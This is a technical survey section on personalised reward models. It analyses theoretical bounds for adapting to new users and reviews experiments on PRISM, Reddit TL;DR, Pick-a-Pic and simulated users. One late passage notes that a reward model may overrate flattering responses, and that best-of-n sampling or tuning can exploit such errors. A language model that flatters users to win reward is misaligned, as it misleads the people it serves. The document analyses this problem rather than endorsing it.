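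This bound is an average over newcomers whose weights don't strongly favour any one direction. For one particular newcomer, Du and colleagues prove a weaker bound, again up to constants and logarithms:

$$s^2\left(\frac{K^2D}{c\,Nm}+\frac{K^2}{c\,m}+\frac{K}{m'}\right).$$

The middle term doesn't shrink as the number of training users grows. This term probably comes from the proof, which uses the training users' total error, including the error in their own weights, to measure the quality of the representation. Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse a different method for Gaussian inputs and obtain a rate of $K^2D/(Nm)+K/m'$ for any new user with bounded weights.

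In that result, the total number of answers, $Nm$, must be much larger than $K^2D$. For the half-spaces of Maurer and colleagues, the number of users alone must be much larger than $K^2D$. With six components and a 4,096-dimensional embedding, $K^2D$ is about 147,000. About 3,300 users giving 45 answers each would supply that many answers. These figures omit constants and are only orders of magnitude, but they show how much the extra assumptions can reduce the number of users needed.

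A learned representation can also make predictions worse than fitting all $D$ weights to the newcomer's ratings alone. Tripuraneni and colleagues find that a shared representation helps when users are diverse and $Nm/m'$ is well above $K^2$. With 45,000 training ratings, 20 ratings from the newcomer and six components, $Nm/m'$ is 2,250 and $K^2$ is 36, so this condition is easily met.

They also prove that every method's worst-case squared error in the learned space is at least of order $KD/(Nm)$. The dependence on $D is therefore unavoidable, and their upper bound is too large by at most a factor of about $K$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

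Joint training of weights and features is non-convex, so it could settle on a poor representation. Another of their theorems shows that, with a penalty that keeps the two at similar sizes, every local minimum within certain size limits is close to the true representation. The theorem requires at least $K^4\max(N,D)$ ratings in total, ignoring constants and logarithms. With six components and more users than dimensions, this means at least 1,296 ratings per user.

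Du and colleagues extend the main result to nonlinear representations, with a measure of complexity in place of $KD$, if all users share the same distribution of inputs. They also replace the limit on $K$ with a penalty on large weights and features. In that version, newcomers' tastes vary in the same proportions as the training users' tastes, so no newcomer cares about a direction that no training user cares about. This makes the separate diversity condition unnecessary, but the theorem again relies on a distribution to relate newcomers to the training users.

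### Rates for choices between responses

A comparison gives a choice, not a rating, so it needs a different loss. Tripuraneni and colleagues, in their later paper on task diversity, cover any bounded Lipschitz loss. For a candidate representation $\varphi$, let $d_i(\varphi)$ be the extra risk that user $i$ incurs when $\varphi$ replaces the true representation and the user gets the best weights for it. The training users are diverse if every newcomer in a chosen class satisfies

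$$d_{\text{new}}(\varphi)\;\le\;\frac1\nu\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i(\varphi)+\epsilon$$

for every $\varphi$. This is the ratio from the warmth and brevity example, plus a small allowance $\epsilon$. For linear features and squared error, it reduces to the condition on singular values.

Their result for logistic regression is the closest to a preference model. Up to constants and logarithms, the newcomer's excess risk is at most

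$$\frac1\nu\left(\sqrt{\frac{K^2D}{Nm}}+\sqrt{\frac Km}\right)+\sqrt{\frac K{m'}}.$$

The bound holds for every new user whose weights are not too large, not just on average over a population. It requires that prompts and responses come from the same distribution for all users, including the new one.

The term $\sqrt{K/m}/\nu$ is a serious limitation when training users answer few questions. It exceeds the newcomer's own term unless $m\ge m'/\nu^2$. To meet this condition with six components and the greatest possible diversity for unit weights, each training user must answer at least 36 times as many comparisons as the newcomer, or at least 720 if the newcomer answers 20.

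Like the main theorem of Du and colleagues, the theorem also requires the number of comparisons per training user, $m$, to be larger than the embedding dimension, $D$. Training users who give that many comparisons may not need a shared representation, so sharing mainly benefits new users. In LoRe's simulation, each user gave 45 comparisons and the embedding had 4,096 dimensions, so $m$ was about 90 times too small.

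The constants are too large for the bound to give a useful numerical guarantee. The representation term in the general theorem includes a factor of 4,096 and a logarithm. With $D=768$, $K=2$ and the other factors set to 1, this term falls below 0.1 only after several quadrillion comparisons.

### Results for preference models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove a new-user result directly for comparisons. Their model is a reward-feature model on top of a fixed embedding. They bound the reward that a newcomer loses when a company tunes a language model to the learned reward, compared with a target model, which can be the best one for that newcomer. For linear features, the bound has the order

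$$C\sqrt{\frac{K^2D}{Nm}+\frac{K^2}{m}+\frac{K}{m'}}.$$

The coefficient $C$ is large if the comparisons rarely include the kinds of response the target model would give. The theorem assumes $m'=m$, but Park and colleagues state that this is only to simplify the analysis and that the result extends to unequal $m'$ and $m$. As in the logistic bound, a term in $m$ remains no matter how many training users there are.

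They assume realisability, diversity and enough comparisons to estimate how the features vary. They also assume that if two representations give a diverse group of users nearly the same rewards on average, one is nearly a rotation of the other on every response. They prove that this last assumption holds for linear features. It seems doubtful for neural networks, because two networks can agree on almost all responses and still differ sharply on a few unusual ones.

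Large rewards weaken the bound severely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers become nearly certain when reward gaps are large, and then reveal little about the exact size of the gap. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, this multiplies the representation part by about 91 and the newcomer's part by 9.5. Between −3 and 3, the factors are about 164,000 and 405. (The paper gives the same value for two constants that are reciprocals by its own definitions; these figures use the definitions.)

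Park and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, no method can reduce a seen user's loss below order $\sqrt{K/m}$. The same limit should apply to a newcomer, because the model must still estimate the newcomer's $K$ weights even if its representation is perfect. This lower bound is better evidence than an upper bound for the claim that newcomers need more comparisons when the model has more personal weights.

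Chen and Wang (2024), in *The Power of Active Multi-Task Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace diversity with a condition on one newcomer: that person's weights must be a combination $\sum_i b_iw_i$ of the training users' weights. The number of training comparisons for a given accuracy is then proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_i|b_i|\Big)^2K(D+N).$$

In the middle row of the earlier table, the preferences of a newcomer who cares only about brevity equal five times those of one kind of user minus five times those of the other. The absolute weights sum to 10, and the square of that sum is 100. For a newcomer who cares only about warmth, the square is about 1. Data from nearly identical users can therefore still be enough for an unusual newcomer, but about a hundred times as much is needed.

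Chen and Wang reduce the total number of comparisons needed by collecting more of them from users with a large $|b_i|$. If a newcomer has exactly the same taste as one of 1,000 training users, sampling all users equally would take up to 1,000 times as many comparisons in their bound. When the company already knows the $b_i$, the newcomer doesn't have to answer any questions. Otherwise the company must estimate the $b_i$ from a small additional sample, and the newcomer's share of the comparisons grows in proportion to $K$. This could suit a company adapting a model to one important client, but it is less practical for a public service, which can't collect new training data for every person who signs up.

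### Diversity among a fixed set of users

Kang (2026) argues in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that user diversity is both necessary and sufficient for efficient personalisation. The theorems concern a fixed, finite set of users, so they don't cover new users. Kang measures regret, the reward users lose because the system's top-ranked response isn't the best one for them.

Kang assumes that each user's best response beats every other response by a fixed margin. Once the estimated rewards are accurate enough relative to this margin, the system always picks the best response and regret stops growing. Kang proves that total regret stays bounded however long the system runs if users are diverse. Without diversity, regret grows at least as fast as $\log T$ over $T$ rounds for any learner in a broad class. When the system learns from logged comparisons, reducing expected regret to $\varepsilon$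 takes only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons.

Under the diversity condition, if a wrong representation paired with nearly correct weights changes users' best responses, it must also noticeably change existing users' rewards, on average over prompts and responses. The condition is satisfied if the weights span all $K$ directions.

However, the claim of necessity appears to be empty. Kang assumes that the possible models form a compact class with continuous rewards. In such a class, two models whose rewards are nearly equal on average must have nearly equal rewards for practically every response. Under the margin assumption, they must then choose the same responses. The diversity condition therefore can't fail while the other assumptions hold, and the $\log T$ lower bound applies to a case that never occurs. Kang's theorem on logged data is consistent with this, because its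 statement assumes only compactness, continuity and the margin.

This makes sense for seen users, because a wrong humour component does them no harm if none of them cares about humour. Diversity among the seen users matters when a new user does care about it.

Kang's simulation used ten users and ten components, and regret nearly stopped growing well before the end of 400,000 rounds. The simulation didn't include a case without diversity. Its diversity score subtracts the average user and then adds up the variation over all directions, so a high score doesn't confirm that users differ in every direction. The score was 17.46, even though ten users can vary in at most nine directions once the average is subtracted.

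### Very few comparisons per training user

Most preference data sets have far fewer than $D$ comparisons per user, and whether a representation is still learnable depends on what else we assume. If users' ideal points are unrelated, Wang, So and Vinayak's impossibility result rules out learning a shared distance from $D$ or fewer comparisons per user. Shared prototypes, or items that fall into low-dimensional groups, can make learning the distance possible.

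For half-spaces with perfect predictions and an unknown distribution of inputs, Aliakbarpour and colleagues' threshold is $K+2$ examples per training user. The representation can therefore be learned even though this is too few examples to learn an accurate classifier for any single user.

If the distribution of inputs is known, even fewer answers can be enough. For Gaussian inputs, Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse a method that averages $y^2xx^\top$ over all inputs $x$ and their ratings $y$, without fitting any user's weights. Ratings tend to be far from zero when an input points along a direction that the user cares about, so those directions stand out in the average. The $K$ strongest directions form the estimated representation. This works with a single rating per user if there are enough diverse users.

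This method fails for comparisons because, if we code the answers as $y=1$ and $y=-1$, $y^2$ is always 1 and the average depends only on the inputs. Two comparisons from each user solve the problem in principle. For a user whose reward gap is $\langle\beta,x\rangle$, with Gaussian $x$ that has equal variance in all directions, the average of $yx$ is a positive multiple of $\beta$. The product $y_1y_2\,x_1x_2^\top$ from two independent comparisons therefore averages to a positive multiple of $\beta\beta^\top$. Averaging over diverse users reveals all $K$ directions, and opposite tastes don't cancel because $\beta$ and $-\beta$ give the same $\beta\beta^\top$.

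This is consistent with the threshold of $K+2$, which applies when the inputs can have any distribution. Real embeddings aren't Gaussian, and for other distributions the average of $yx$ can point in a different direction from $\beta$. LoRe and PAL also fit separate weights for each user, so they still generally need more than $K$ comparisons from each.

### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its rows measure different kinds of error, so their values are not directly comparable. The row for Maurer and colleagues gives the linear case, with inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere and weights that grow like $\sqrt D$. The row for Barreto and colleagues uses their variances within and between users and $g_\alpha$, the logarithm of the size of the model class.

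| Result | Main assumptions | Bound for a new user | Can $m'$ differ from $m$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer and colleagues | Users drawn at random from one population | Excess risk: $K\sqrt{D/N}+\sqrt{K/m}$ | No |
| Chen and colleagues (PAL) | Random draws, linear $f$, uniform items | Excess risk: $\sqrt{(D^2+DK^2)/N}+\sqrt{K/m}$ | No |
| Barreto and colleagues | Random draws, adaptation as part of the model | Excess risk over the best model that also adapts: $\sqrt{g_\alpha(V_{\text{within}}/m+V_{\text{between}})/N}$ | Yes, if training also fits weights to $m'$ answers |
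| Aliakbarpour and colleagues | Random draws, half-spaces | Excess error $\varepsilon$ with $N\approx K^2D/\varepsilon^4$ and $m,m'\approx K/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | Realisable, diverse, ratings, $m$ above $D$ | Squared error: $KD/(Nm)+K/m'$, on average over newcomers | Yes, if $m'\le cm$ |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues, linear features | Realisable, diverse, ratings, Gaussian inputs | Squared error: $K^2D/(Nm)+K/m'$ | Yes |
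| Tripuraneni and colleagues, logistic regression | Realisable, diverse, same inputs for all, $m$ above $D$ | Excess risk: $\frac1\nu\big(\sqrt{K^2D/(Nm)}+\sqrt{K/m}\big)+\sqrt{K/m'}$ | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | Realisable, diverse, unique representation | Reward lost: $C\sqrt{K^2D/(Nm)+K^2/m+K/m'}$ | Yes, by an extension that the paper mentions |
| Chen and Wang | Realisable, newcomer a combination of training users | Reward lost: proportional to $\sum_i\lvert b_i\rvert\sqrt{KD/(Nm)+K/m}$ | Yes |
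| Kang | Realisable, fixed users, fixed margin | None | Not applicable |

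## Experiments on held-out users

The bounds are too loose to predict an accuracy, so a company has to run experiments to learn how well a model adapts to a new user from a few answers. The results depend heavily on whether those answers come from rules written by researchers, existing reward models, or real people. Adaptation works very well for rule-based users, whose tastes differ sharply and who never contradict themselves. For real people judging text, the best methods have so far gained only one or two percentage points over a single reward for everybody.

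In all these studies, accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward, so guessing scores 50%.

### Two groups that disagree about length

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. This version keeps the real workers and summaries but uses artificial preferences, with a majority of workers always preferring the longer summary and a minority always preferring the shorter one. The training users were the ten workers with the most data, at least 1,000 comparisons each. For new users, they took 31 other workers, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest shorter ones, and relabelled their comparisons to match.

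The experiments compared PAL with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. All the PAL models here have two prototypes and build on OPT-350M, a small language model.

| Model | Seen users | New users, 10 comparisons | New users, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-B, language model also trained | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
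| PAL-B, language model frozen | 79.5% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| PAL-A, language model also trained | 90.0% | 73.4% | 74.4% |
| PAL-A, language model frozen | 52.9% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| Personalised DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% (no adaptation) | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% (no adaptation) | – |

Personalised DPO learns a vector for each training user but gives every new user the same general vector. PAL-B's 36-point lead therefore shows the value of using a new user's answers at all, rather than comparing two ways of using them. Personalised DPO's 55% is also a weak baseline, because always choosing the longer summary would score about 70% on these new users.

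The task is about as easy as personalisation can be, because users differ in one yes-or-no trait, and a single comparison between summaries of clearly different lengths reveals it. This is why PAL-B gains almost nothing between 10 and 100 comparisons. Ten training users were enough because they included both groups.

With a trained language model, PAL-A predicts seen users' preferences almost as well as PAL-B does, but is 16 points worse on new users even after 100 comparisons, so a shortage of comparisons can't be the cause. Its representation may fit the ten workers too closely, or adaptation may get stuck at a poor solution, since fitting PAL-A's weights may not be a convex problem here.

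In Chen and colleagues' simulation with five prototypes, 40 comparisons were enough for new users to match seen users. Tastes varied continuously, answers were noiseless, and each training user had given 50 comparisons. In a simpler simulation with three true groups of users, models with one, two and three prototypes scored 72%, 84% and 91%.

### Thirteen likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who differ in many ways at once. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and the share of its words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 8,192 possible users. A user always prefers the response with the higher total. The model isn't given these features and has to learn its own from the answers.

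The prompts and responses come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training comparisons in the version they used. In the standard setting, 60 simulated raters supplied the training answers, and every user liked each feature with a probability of 70%. Barreto and colleagues then tested a model with 32 personal weights on 500 new users:

| Comparisons from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
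|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% |

A single reward for everybody scored 62.6%. Adaptation therefore leaves a new user who answers five questions worse off, because many combinations of 13 tastes fit those answers. A company could probably avoid this loss by starting from the average weights and moving away from them only as answers accumulate.

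The bounds suggest that the loss from having few answers shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m'}$. In percentage points, the curve $83.2-40.2/\sqrt{m'}$ passes through the results for 10 and 90 comparisons and comes within one point of the three results in between. This is not good support for the theory, because $80.1-95.3/m'$ fits just as well. The confidence intervals, which reach 8 points either way at 30 comparisons, are too wide to tell the two curves apart. Neither curve fits the results below ten comparisons.

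Accuracy on new users rose as Barreto and colleagues increased the number of raters from 20 to 100, while accuracy on the training raters tended to fall. We would expect this from the uniform bound of Maurer and colleagues, since the gap between training users and new users should narrow as $N$ grows. However, the experiment kept the number of comparisons per rater roughly constant, so the total number also grew fivefold. The result is therefore equally consistent with bounds that depend on $N$ alone and bounds that depend on $Nm$.

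Another experiment broke the assumption that raters and new users come from one population. New users liked each feature with a probability of 65%, while the probability for the raters varied. The mismatch hurt both models, but the single reward much more. Task diversity may explain the difference. Even if raters like each feature with a probability of 94%, $\nu$ is 23% of its maximum, so their answers carry information about every feature. A single reward learns only the raters' average taste, which differs from that of the new users.

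### Reward models in place of people

Reward models trained on human judgements make less artificial simulated users than a list of 13 features. Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models as users on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models have scored every response. In each round, one reward model served as the new user and provided 50 comparisons, while the others served as raters. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the single reward in most rounds.

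The test overstates how often these "users" disagree. Barreto and colleagues kept only the examples on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, because the models otherwise agreed too much for personalisation to matter. They expect a larger advantage with real individuals, since each reward model already averages over many people. This is plausible, but individuals answer less consistently than a reward model, which would make adaptation harder.

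*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* tests its encoder method, VRF, on simulated users who each combine PersonalLLM's reward models with different weights. The results for the most diverse users show why separate scores for new users matter:

| Method | Seen users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 90.3% | 90.5% |
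| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF ranks second among these methods for seen users but last for new ones. It averages 87.7%, with a 13-point difference between the two groups. Its sensitivity to the starting point for training may explain this difference. LoRe does almost as well for new users as for seen ones, but it doesn't beat the single reward on either group.

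The single reward's score of 90.5% also shows that these "very diverse" users disagree little. When the simulated users were nearly uniform, its score on new users rose to 94.6%, and PReF's gap between seen and new users shrank to 4 points.

### Language models that read the answers

A company could also put a new user's past comparisons into a language model's prompt instead of fitting personal weights. In Barreto and colleagues' test with 13 features, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored no better than chance with ten comparisons in the prompt, while the reward-feature model scored 70.5%. Barreto and colleagues suspect that both models ignored the examples and applied their default standard for a good response. In a further check that supports this, Gemini scored 63% with no examples and 62% with ten for a user who always preferred the response that GPT-4 had rated more helpful.

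Both language models date from 2024. Real users are a fairer test of them than preferences about adverbs and vowels. *P-GenRM* (2026) used Llama 3.1, also from 2024, as a judge for users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena). The 70-billion-parameter version scored 54.0% on PRISM and 57.0% on Chatbot Arena. Giving it the PRISM users' demographics added only 0.2 points. A reward model fine-tuned on comparisons scored 63.4% on PRISM and 71.1% on Chatbot Arena.

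Language models do better when they first work out what a user's answers have in common. *One Adapts to Any* includes SynthesizeMe, in which a language model writes a description of the user from past comparisons and then uses it to judge new pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, SynthesizeMe scored 63.4% on new PRISM users, close to the 64.2% scored by a single trained reward model.

Newer models also fall short. On *Personalized RewardBench*, none scored above 76%, while an oracle came close to 100%, so ambiguous questions can't explain much of the gap. None of these results shows how well a leading model of late 2026 would do with a real user's comparisons in its prompt. Some recent work still doesn't use real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) tests personalised reward models on PersonalLLM and on two versions of UltraFeedback with constructed preferences.

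### Real people judging text

Two 2026 studies, *One Adapts to Any* and the VRF study, compare several methods on real users of PRISM and Reddit TL;DR, using the users' own answers. *One Adapts to Any* averages its results over 20 random splits of the 1,287 PRISM users and 40 Reddit workers into seen and unseen halves. Each Reddit training user supplies 100 or 150 comparisons.

Meta Reward Modeling and most of the methods compared with it use frozen embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while the VRF study fully trains a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. The table gives accuracy on new users, with 150 comparisons from each Reddit training user.

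| Method | PRISM, 8B embeddings | Reddit, 8B embeddings | PRISM, 0.6B model | Reddit, 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 64.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.8% | 59.7% | 61.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.5% | – | – |
| VRF | – | – | 61.6% | 62.4% |

The best method in each study beats the single reward by 0.7 to 2 points. *One Adapts to Any* reports a slightly larger advantage for its own method (65.2% on PRISM and 69.8% on Reddit), but those figures use embeddings from a newer reward model than those used for the rival methods. The table gives the method's results with the older embeddings.

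A company with a limited budget would probably gain more accuracy from a better base model than from any of these personalisation methods. The single reward is 4 points better on PRISM and 8 points better on Reddit in the study with the larger model, although other differences between the studies may contribute. The older methods also rank differently across the studies, with LoRe beating PAL on PRISM in one and losing to it in the other.

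Predictions are about as accurate for seen users as for new ones. Seen users score 64.8% on PRISM and 69.0% on Reddit with Meta Reward Modeling, and 62.1% and 63.3% with VRF. This similarity is weak evidence that the representations transfer almost perfectly, because the single reward has no gap either. Personal weights improve predictions by only a point, so failing to transfer them can't reduce accuracy by much more than that.

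In *One Adapts to Any*, every method tested improved steadily with more comparisons from new users, though LoRe gained noticeably only with larger numbers of them. VRF was the most accurate method on PRISM with any number of comparisons from one to nine, and its lead over the next best, PAL, was largest, at 1.9%, with a single comparison. These results suggest that what a model has learned about typical users matters most when a new user has given few comparisons. Training Meta Reward Modeling without its learned starting point lowered its accuracy on new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's.

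### Data that hide disagreement

The small gains may reflect the data as much as the methods. The team that collected Reddit TL;DR gave its workers a strict rubric and compared their answers with its own. As Chen and colleagues point out in an early version of their paper, the team kept only workers who agreed with it often enough. This selected for workers with similar judgements.

That early version also tested PAL on the workers' own preferences in Reddit TL;DR, before relabelling the data by length. Accuracy on seen users was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so adding prototypes made no real difference. On the relabelled data, a second prototype raised PAL-B's accuracy from 60% to 93%, which shows that the method can find two groups when they exist. Either the workers' own answers contain no such groups, or PAL could not detect them with the frozen sentence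 embeddings it used at the time.

Because PRISM's users each held their own conversations, we can't count how often they disagree. We also don't know how often the same person would repeat an answer, so the best achievable accuracy is unknown, and a score of 65% might be far from it or quite close.

In Pick-a-Pic's training set, users agreed on 94.4% of the image pairs they shared. The validation and test sets contain 2,714 such pairs and no disagreements. The training set's rate would give about 150, so those two sets probably contain filtered or duplicated records. Chen and colleagues concluded that users in Pick-a-Pic disagree too little for personalisation and used a single prototype for the dataset. To test PAL on images, they added red and blue colour filters and assigned each user a favourite colour. PAL then scored 95.2% on seen users, compared with 75.4% for a single reward.

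A newer study casts doubt on the view that Pick-a-Pic users are all alike. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, scored images along 50 shared dimensions, such as combinations of style, colour and mood, and fitted 50 weights to each of 631 real users. They tested the weights on 50 further comparisons per user. For users with 31 to 60 training comparisons, the results were:

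| Scoring network | One set of weights for everybody | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 65.1% | 74.7% |
| Also trained on these users' comparisons | 69.3% | 76.4% |

Adding a shared average to the personal weights raised the last figure to 77.1%. The first row is closer to a test on new users, because the network is fixed before the weights are fitted. The images that defined the 50 dimensions also came from people who had given few answers, while each test user had given more than 60.

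A gain of almost 10 points is hard to reconcile with 94.4% agreement. If two people judged each repeated pair, a model that always knew the more popular answer would be right about 97% of the time, so personal taste could add at most 3 points. The repeated pairs may be unusual, since they make up only about 2.5% of a dataset with more than 500,000 comparisons. Or personal weights may capture more than taste. A user who mostly asks for portraits needs different weights from one who asks for landscapes, even if both would agree about every picture. The weights would still improve predictions of each user's next choice, but the gain wouldn't be evidence that people disagree.

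### Measured trends and the bounds

The theory predicts that a model with more personal weights needs more answers from each new user. Chen and colleagues saw this in a simulation in which each user had one of four personas, such as an interest in art or in mathematics, and answered whether they agreed with various statements. With two prototypes, accuracy on new users levelled off as those users gave more answers. Models with more prototypes needed more answers to fit a new user's weights. In Barreto and colleagues' experiment, models with 32 or 128 components were still improving slightly at 90 comparisons.

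However, the number of weights isn't a reliable guide by itself. Bai and colleagues fitted 50 weights to between 31 and 60 comparisons, few enough that unrestricted weights could often match every answer. The method still worked, probably because they penalised large weights. This agrees with the general theorem of Maurer and colleagues, whose fitting term depends on the length of the weight vector and the size of the features, and only indirectly on $K$.

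The bounds disagree about whether more comparisons from each training user improve the representation. Both 2026 studies provide a small test on Reddit TL;DR by using either 100 or 150 comparisons per user, with the same number of training users. In one study, accuracy on new users rose by 0.2 points for LoRe and 0.5 for Meta Reward Modeling. In the other, LoRe's accuracy did not change. But the single reward also gained 0.4 and 1.4 points, so the additional data may have improved predictions of what everybody likes. A 50% increase in comparisons per user is too small to show whether the term falls with $N$ or with $Nm$.

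The experiments needed far less data than the bounds require. PAL-B came within 1.2 points of its seen-user accuracy after ten comparisons from each new user. For the fitting term in Chen and colleagues' theorem to be that small with two prototypes, each new user would have to provide about 125,000 comparisons. The experiment had ten training users, while the representation term requires billions. This comparison is rough, because the theorem covers a linear version of PAL-A and measures the gap to the best possible model rather than to accuracy on seen users.

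Barreto and colleagues' results are similar. In the square-root curve above, the loss from limited answers is about $0.4/\sqrt{m'}$. The fitting term for PAL with 32 prototypes is $17/\sqrt{m'}$, about 40 times as large, so it would require some 1,800 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the two models and losses differ.

Part of the difference comes from the simple test populations, which give noiseless answers and contain either two groups or 13 independent tastes. Pretraining probably explains much of the rest. The bounds allow for every representation in a large class, but a pretrained language model already encodes length, tone and subject before it is trained on any comparisons. The choice of pretrained model matters a great deal in practice. When Chen and colleagues replaced OPT-350M with DistilBERT, a different small language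 model, the frozen version of PAL-A rose from 53% to 73% on seen users, with the same ten workers and the same comparisons.

PRISM is large enough to test the predicted effect of $N$ on real people. Researchers could train on $N = 50$, 100, 200, 400 and 600 users, hold the total number of comparisons fixed where possible, and measure accuracy on the same group of new users each time. They would have to subtract the accuracy gained by a single reward shared by all users and trained on the same data, because only the remainder would come from a better representation of how people differ.

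## What the bounds leave open about a particular new user

Experiments on held-out users usually report average accuracy, and the risk that Maurer and colleagues bound is also an average. Suppose a company had enough data to prove that this average is at most 0.05 above the benchmark. This would be a strong result for the company, because it serves everybody, but Ana would learn little from it about the predictions she will get.

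### What an average can hide

An average excess risk of 0.05 could mean that every new user has an excess of 0.05, that 10% have an excess of 0.5 and the rest have none, or that 5% have an excess of 1 and the rest have none. In the last case, the model would get every answer from those 5% wrong, although the best model in the class would get them all right. We can't tell from the theorem which group Ana belongs to.

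The harm can be even more widespread, because some users' excess risk can be negative and offset other users' losses. In the earlier population, 51% of users care only about warmth and 49% only about brevity. If the model has a single component, the benchmark uses warmth. If training picks brevity instead, and answers are noiseless, the error rises from 0 to 0.5 for warmth users and falls from 0.5 to 0 for brevity users. The average excess is only 0.01, but the model does no better than guessing for 51% of users. This can't happen if one representation is best for everybody.

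The total risk is never negative, so Markov's inequality still applies. If the average risk is 0.25, at most half of all users can have a risk of 0.5 or more.

The average also covers the answers a user happens to give. Ana's excess risk could be 0.02 for nine in ten sets of answers and 0.32 for the tenth, which again averages 0.05. A user with ordinary taste can therefore get poor weights from an unlucky set of answers.

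It is hard to tell how much accuracy varies between real users. *One Adapts to Any* reports accuracy well below chance for the worst-served 10% of unseen PRISM users, but each user has only about three test conversations, so some users will score badly by luck. The last column shows what we would see if the model were right 65% of the time for every user and each user had ten independent test comparisons, which is a plausible number.

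| Unseen PRISM users | Measured accuracy | Expected if all users are equally well served |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 44% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 53% |

Because the match is close, these figures give no evidence that the model serves some people better than others. They also don't prove that it serves everyone equally well, and finding out would take many more test comparisons per person.

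### Customers who differ from the recruits

Barreto and colleagues note that the raters a company recruits may not represent the people it will serve. If 10% of customers are of a kind the company never recruited, and the rest match the recruits, the average risk rises by at most 0.1, because the loss lies between 0 and 1. But the whole increase falls on the new kind of customer, whose risk could be as high as 1.

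If the company knows the groups, it can reweight its results. Suppose people over 70 are 2% of recruits but 20% of customers, with a risk of 0.45 against 0.20 for everyone else. The average risk is then 0.205 for recruits and 0.25 for customers. But 1,000 recruits include only 20 people over 70, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 0.30 either way on that group's risk, even if the company measured each person's error perfectly. The only reliable way to narrow this margin is to recruit more people from the group.

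Reweighting also can't correct for a difference that nobody has recorded. For example, contractors who rate responses for a living may read more carefully than customers do, and no demographic variable would show it.

### Tastes the model can't express

A user whose choices no model in the class can predict well adds nothing to the average excess risk. In the earlier example, the two prototypes prefer 50 and 300 words. Suppose a new user, Ben, wants 600. The closest mixture puts all its weight on the 300-word prototype. If the responses Ben compares have lengths spread evenly between 0 and 600 words, this mixture predicts exactly half of his answers correctly. No other mixture does better, so his excess risk is zero even though the predictions are no better than chance.

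Chen and colleagues suggest learning new prototypes continually as users like Ben arrive. This seems the right direction, but it gives up much of the few-shot advantage. A new prototype in PAL-A has as many unknown numbers as the embedding has dimensions, so Ben's own answers can't determine it, and the company has to wait for other people like him. Their theorem assumes the representation stays fixed after training, so it doesn't cover this procedure.

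A company can at least notice that something is wrong, because the fitted model will mispredict many of Ben's adaptation answers. The same happens with a user who answers inconsistently, but repeating a few questions helps to tell the two apart, because Ben will give the same answers again.

### Responses unlike those the user judged

Suppose that all the responses Ben judges during adaptation are shorter than 300 words. He always picks the longer one, and so does a model with an ideal length of 300 words. The model therefore makes no errors on these comparisons or on any later ones of the same kind. It fails only when longer responses are involved, such as a choice between 400 and 600 words, where Ben picks 600 and the model picks 400. The theorems exclude such cases by assuming that later comparisons come from the same source as the adaptation comparisons.

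Companies break this assumption when they use the reward to change what the language model writes. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives top scores to 2% of responses, perhaps because they flatter the user. Only about 4% of random pairs include such a response, so the mistake raises the risk by at most 0.04. But if the company generates 40 responses to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest reward (best-of-$n$ sampling), the user sees an overrated response about 55% of the time.

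Best-of-$n$ sampling can make any kind of response at most $n$ times as common. Tuning the language model directly to the reward has no such limit, unless the company penalises departures from the original model. *One Adapts to Any* warns that personalised rewards may be especially easy to exploit, because they are based on a small and possibly narrow set of answers. That is plausible, but the paper's experiments didn't include tuning a language model, so they couldn't measure the effect.

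Barreto and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling. They generated 40 responses per prompt with two Gemma 2 models, which gave a different mix of responses from the training data, and fitted weights for each of 500 new simulated users to 30 comparisons. The simulated users preferred the personalised model's pick to the single reward model's pick more often than the reverse, and the advantage grew with $n$. This is encouraging evidence that learned features can remain useful under moderate selection. However, both reward models were used to select responses, so comparing them doesn't show how much either one overestimated the value of the responses it selected.

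The best way to handle the shift is to keep collecting comparisons between responses that the current language model writes. The adaptation data then follow the shift, but the user has to answer more questions.

### Changing tastes

*One Adapts to Any* assumes that preferences don't change during adaptation, and notes that existing benchmarks mostly record people's preferences at a single moment. If a user's tastes change, their old answers gradually become misleading, and a company has to decide how far back in those answers to look.

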